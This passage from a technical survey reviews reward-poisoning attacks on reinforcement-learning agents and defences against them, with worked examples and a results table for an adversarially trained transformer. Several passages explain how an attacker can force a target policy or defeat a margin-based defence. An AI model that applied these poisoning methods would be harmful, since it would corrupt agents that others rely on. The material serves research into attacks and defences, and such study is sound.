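Limits on the size of rewards can also prevent an attack from succeeding with little manipulation, even if the learner keeps a table. In *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022) studied an attacker who sits between the agent and its environment. The attacker can change rewards, replace the agent's actions before they take effect, or do both. It intervenes only when the agent departs from the target policy, and its false rewards must lie between 0 and 1, like the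 real ones.

The counterexample has two states, A and B, and episodes of two steps. Staying earns 0.25 in A and 0.6 in B, while moving earns 1 in either state. The attacker wants the agent always to stay. From A, staying twice earns 0.5. Moving to B and then staying there earns at least 0.6, even if the attacker reduces the reward for moving from 1 to 0. Changing rewards alone therefore fails, because always staying still earns at least 0.1 less.

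Swapping actions alone also fails. If the attacker turns every move into a stay, an agent that tries to move from A receives 0.25 and remains there, just as if it had chosen to stay. Moving then ties with staying, which isn't enough for the attack to succeed.

The two methods work together. The attacker turns the move into a stay and reports a reward of 0, so an agent in A that tries to move and then stays earns only 0.25, compared with 0.5 for staying twice. The attacker needs no knowledge of the environment. If the learner's regret grows like $\sqrt T$, so does the total corruption the attack requires. Rangi and colleagues show that no attack can succeed in general with slower growth, because an existing robust algorithm tolerates any total corruption that grows more slowly than $\sqrt T$.

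The failure of reward changes alone depends on the rule that the attacker must not change the rewards for the target policy's actions. In the counterexample, an attacker who also raised the first reward for staying in A by slightly more than 0.1 would succeed, but would have to make that change in every episode that starts in A. If every episode starts in A, the target policy never reaches B, so the attacker can instead cut the reward for staying in B to 0, which changes rewards only when the agent deviates from that policy. Rangi and colleagues' rule forbids this because staying is also the target action in B, but the linear test allows it.

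Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues report that their test gives $\varepsilon^*=-0.1$ for the counterexample. This result requires that the learner can start in either state and that false rewards stay above 0. The norm limit in their program isn't strict enough by itself, because it would allow a reward of −1 for moving.

Rangi and colleagues show that if rewards are unbounded, an attacker can impose any target policy by changing rewards alone, again with an attack cost of order $\sqrt T$ and without knowing the environment. The attacker estimates the rewards but not the transitions. It assumes that deviating from the target policy leads to the highest possible reward at every later step and that following it leads to the lowest, and makes the penalty for deviating large enough to cover the difference. This avoids the long exploration phase of the U2 attack, but the false rewards can fall far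 below the true range. With true rewards between 0.25 and 1 and episodes of 100 steps, the agent would receive about −74 for deviating at the first step. A learner that rejects impossible rewards would stop this attack, but not the one that also swaps actions.

### Working backwards from the poisoned rewards

A learner can also try to work out what the attacker changed. In Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, the learner knows the transition probabilities but sees only the poisoned rewards $\hat R$. It assumes that the attacker made the smallest change, in Euclidean norm, that puts the target policy ahead of every other deterministic policy by a margin $\varepsilon$. The target policy is no secret, because it is the best policy under $\hat R$. The learner then chooses the policy with the best worst case:

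$$\max_\pi\ \min_R\ \rho^\pi(R)\quad\text{such that}\quad \hat R=\mathcal A(R,\pi^\dagger,\varepsilon).$$

Here $\rho^\pi(R)$ is the policy's expected discounted reward multiplied by $1-\gamma$, and $\mathcal A$ is the attack. The minimum is over all true rewards that the attack would have turned into $\hat R$.

A bandit with two arms shows how this works. The true rewards are 1 for the first arm and 0 for the second, which is the attacker's target, and the margin is 0.1. The smallest attack lowers the first reward to 0.45 and raises the second to 0.55. The learner sees that the second arm leads by exactly 0.1, which is where a minimal attack would stop. The true rewards must therefore be $0.45+\alpha$ and $0.55-\alpha$ for some $\alpha\ge0$. If the learner pulls the first arm with probability $p$, its true average reward is

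$$0.55-0.1p+\alpha(2p-1).$$

If $p$ is below one half, a large enough $\alpha$ can make the result arbitrarily bad. If $p$ is one half or more, the worst case is $\alpha=0$, and the best choice is $p=\tfrac12$. The learner then earns 0.5 for any $\alpha$, because the two changes cancel out, whereas it would have earned 0 without the defence.

In an MDP, the learner looks for "tight" actions, those that would put the agent exactly $\varepsilon$ behind the target policy if it took them in one state and otherwise followed the target. These are the only actions that a minimal attack could have pushed down from a better position. Write $\psi^\pi(s,a)$ for the discounted share of time that policy $\pi$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\pi_{s,a}$ for the policy that deviates from the target only by taking $a$ in $s$. The defence solves

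$$\max_\psi\ \langle\psi,\hat R\rangle\quad\text{such that}\quad \big\langle\psi^{\pi_{s,a}}-\psi^{\pi^\dagger},\,\psi\big\rangle\ge0\ \text{ for every tight }(s,a),$$

where $\psi$ must be the time shares of some policy. All the constraints are linear, so the problem is easy to solve. Each one plays the role of $p\ge\tfrac12$ in the bandit. It ensures that the learner can't lose if the attacker concealed a larger advantage for that action.

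Banihashem and colleagues proved that the resulting policy's true score is at least its score under the poisoned rewards. The learner can compute the poisoned score, so it knows a minimum for its true performance. They also compared the defended agent's loss with an undefended one's. If actions don't affect which state comes next, the defended agent's loss is at most the larger of $\hat\Delta$ and

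$$\tfrac12(\Delta+\varepsilon)+\hat\Delta-\varepsilon,$$

where $\Delta$ is the loss without a defence and $\hat\Delta$ is how far the defence trails the target under the poisoned rewards. In the bandit, this gives $0.55+0.05-0.1=0.5$, which is exactly the loss. Where actions strongly affect the next state, there may be no such bound, and the defended agent can even do worse than the undefended one.

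On the four-state chain that Rakhsha and colleagues used for their attacks, the optimal policy has a true score of 0.34 and the target policy has −0.42. The defence scores 0.03, recovering about three fifths of the difference. Its policy takes the target action in three states and a different action 94% of the time in the fourth.

### Misjudging the margin

A real learner wouldn't know the attacker's margin, so Banihashem and colleagues let it choose an upper limit, $\varepsilon_D$. If there was an attack and the limit is high enough, the learner does as well as if it knew the exact margin, because the smallest lead in the poisoned rewards reveals it. In the bandit, a learner with a limit of 0.3 finds a lead of 0.1 and still splits its pulls equally.

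If the limit is too low, the defence does nothing. A learner with a limit of 0.05 treats a lead of 0.1 as too big to come from an attack, so it adopts the target policy. A high limit does harm when there was no attack. If the rewards really are 0 and 1, a learner with no upper limit treats them as a possible attack with a margin of 1, so it pulls each arm half the time and earns 0.5 instead of 1. It is impossible to tell from the rewards alone which mistake the learner is making.

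An attacker who knows the limit can get past the defence completely by changing the rewards slightly more. If the limit is 0.2, the attacker in the bandit needs a margin just above 0.2, which means changing each reward by slightly more than 0.6 instead of 0.55, an increase of about 9%. Banihashem and colleagues acknowledge that a large enough margin always defeats the defence, and they leave the full interaction between attacker and defender to future work.

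The defence also depends on identifying which actions are tight. Banihashem and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to the rewards in two small navigation tasks. The defence still did better than the target policy, but noise added after the attack hurt it more than noise added before, because the tight actions' margins were no longer exactly equal. A looser tolerance helped with noisy rewards but could lower the score when there was no noise. An attacker could presumably cause the same problem deliberately by giving each altered action a slightly different margin.

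### Must a defence assume a particular attacker?

All of this holds only if the attacker changes the rewards no more than it needs to, as the defence assumes. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2023) reply, in the journal version of *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, that no defence can offer guarantees without some assumption about the attack. Other robust learners assume a limit on the attacker's budget or on the number of corrupted episodes. Banihashem et al. consider their own assumption fairly natural for a strategic attacker.

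A learner has to assume something about the attack, since otherwise any true rewards would be consistent with what it sees. A learner designed for a certain attack budget is also safe from smaller attacks, but one that expects the smallest attack that would succeed may be unprotected against an attack slightly larger than necessary.

The learner also needs to know how the attacker measures the size of its changes to the rewards. Banihashem and colleagues show that if the measure could be anything, no policy has a guaranteed minimum score. If the learner knows only that the attacker minimises some $p$-norm with finite $p$, a guarantee exists, but finding the best defence is NP-hard. Finding it is a convex problem if the learner knows that the attacker uses the 1-norm or the 2-norm. If the attacker minimises the largest single change, finding the best defence is NP-hard, and for some poisoned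 rewards there is no guarantee.

Nika and colleagues let the attacker's margin change. The attacker poisons a new set of rewards in each of $T$ rounds and adjusts its margin to the learner's past behaviour, while the learner adjusts its own limit. The learner's total shortfall against the best fixed limit grows only like $\sqrt T$, even if the true rewards change adversarially. Defences that ignore the attack's structure or the poisoned rewards can have a shortfall proportional to $T$. However, the result assumes that the learner sees its policy's true score after every round and that the attacker cannot falsify it.

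### Training against simulated attackers

Sasnauskas and colleagues train a defence instead of deriving one. Their in-context agent is a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, and it predicts the best next action from its record of past actions and rewards. An attacker who falsifies rewards in that record poisons what the agent learns as it processes the record.

The agent first learns from clean records of many tasks. It then plays 200 tasks at once, each with its own attacker. The attackers learn to reduce the agent's true reward and are penalized if their changes exceed a budget. Meanwhile, the agent learns to predict the truly best action from the falsified record. This is meant to teach it which rewards to distrust. For example, if every arm of a bandit has a true average between 0 and 1, a reward of −2 is probably false.

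The main tests used bandits with five arms and 500 steps, where the attacker could falsify 40% of the rewards. Sasnauskas and colleagues tested both adaptive and non-adaptive attackers, and both kinds had trained against the defended agent. The table gives total regret, so lower is better. An agent choosing arms at random would have a regret of about 167. crUCB is a version of UCB that discards the most extreme rewards for each arm.

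| Learner | Non-adaptive attack | Adaptive attack | Random changes | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against non-adaptive attackers | 22.8 | 88.1 | 39.7 | 13.8 |
| Trained against adaptive attackers | 38.0 | 37.1 | 41.4 | 21.3 |
| Same transformer, no defence | 61.6 | 97.9 | 37.3 | 12.1 |
| Thompson sampling | 106.3 | 90.2 | 34.1 | 9.1 |
| crUCB | 88.4 | 85.1 | 32.0 | 15.8 |

Training works well against the kind of attacker the agent was trained against. An agent trained only against non-adaptive attackers does no better against an adaptive one than crUCB, which needs no training. Training against adaptive attackers fixes this, but it raises the regret without an attack from 13.8 to 21.3. Both trained agents do worse than the ordinary algorithms against random changes.

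The advantage was smaller in a task with states, a 5-by-5 grid with one goal worth 1 and another worth 2. The defended agent collected a reward of 242 per episode under attack, compared with 144 for the undefended transformer facing an attacker trained against it. Natural policy gradient, a standard method, collected about as much as the defended agent against the same attacker, but only after 100 episodes of practice on that grid. Without an attack, the defended agent collected 267 and the undefended one 307. The attackers on the grid were non-adaptive.

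This defence also depends on assumptions about the attacker, though they are built into the training rather than written as equations. The attackers in the experiments only tried to lower the agent's reward, so the results don't show how well the agent would resist an attacker with a target policy. Sasnauskas and colleagues also have no proof that the training converges, and it requires someone to supply the best action for each training task. When they replaced 30% of those actions with the second-best arm, regret under a non-adaptive attack rose from 24 to 41.
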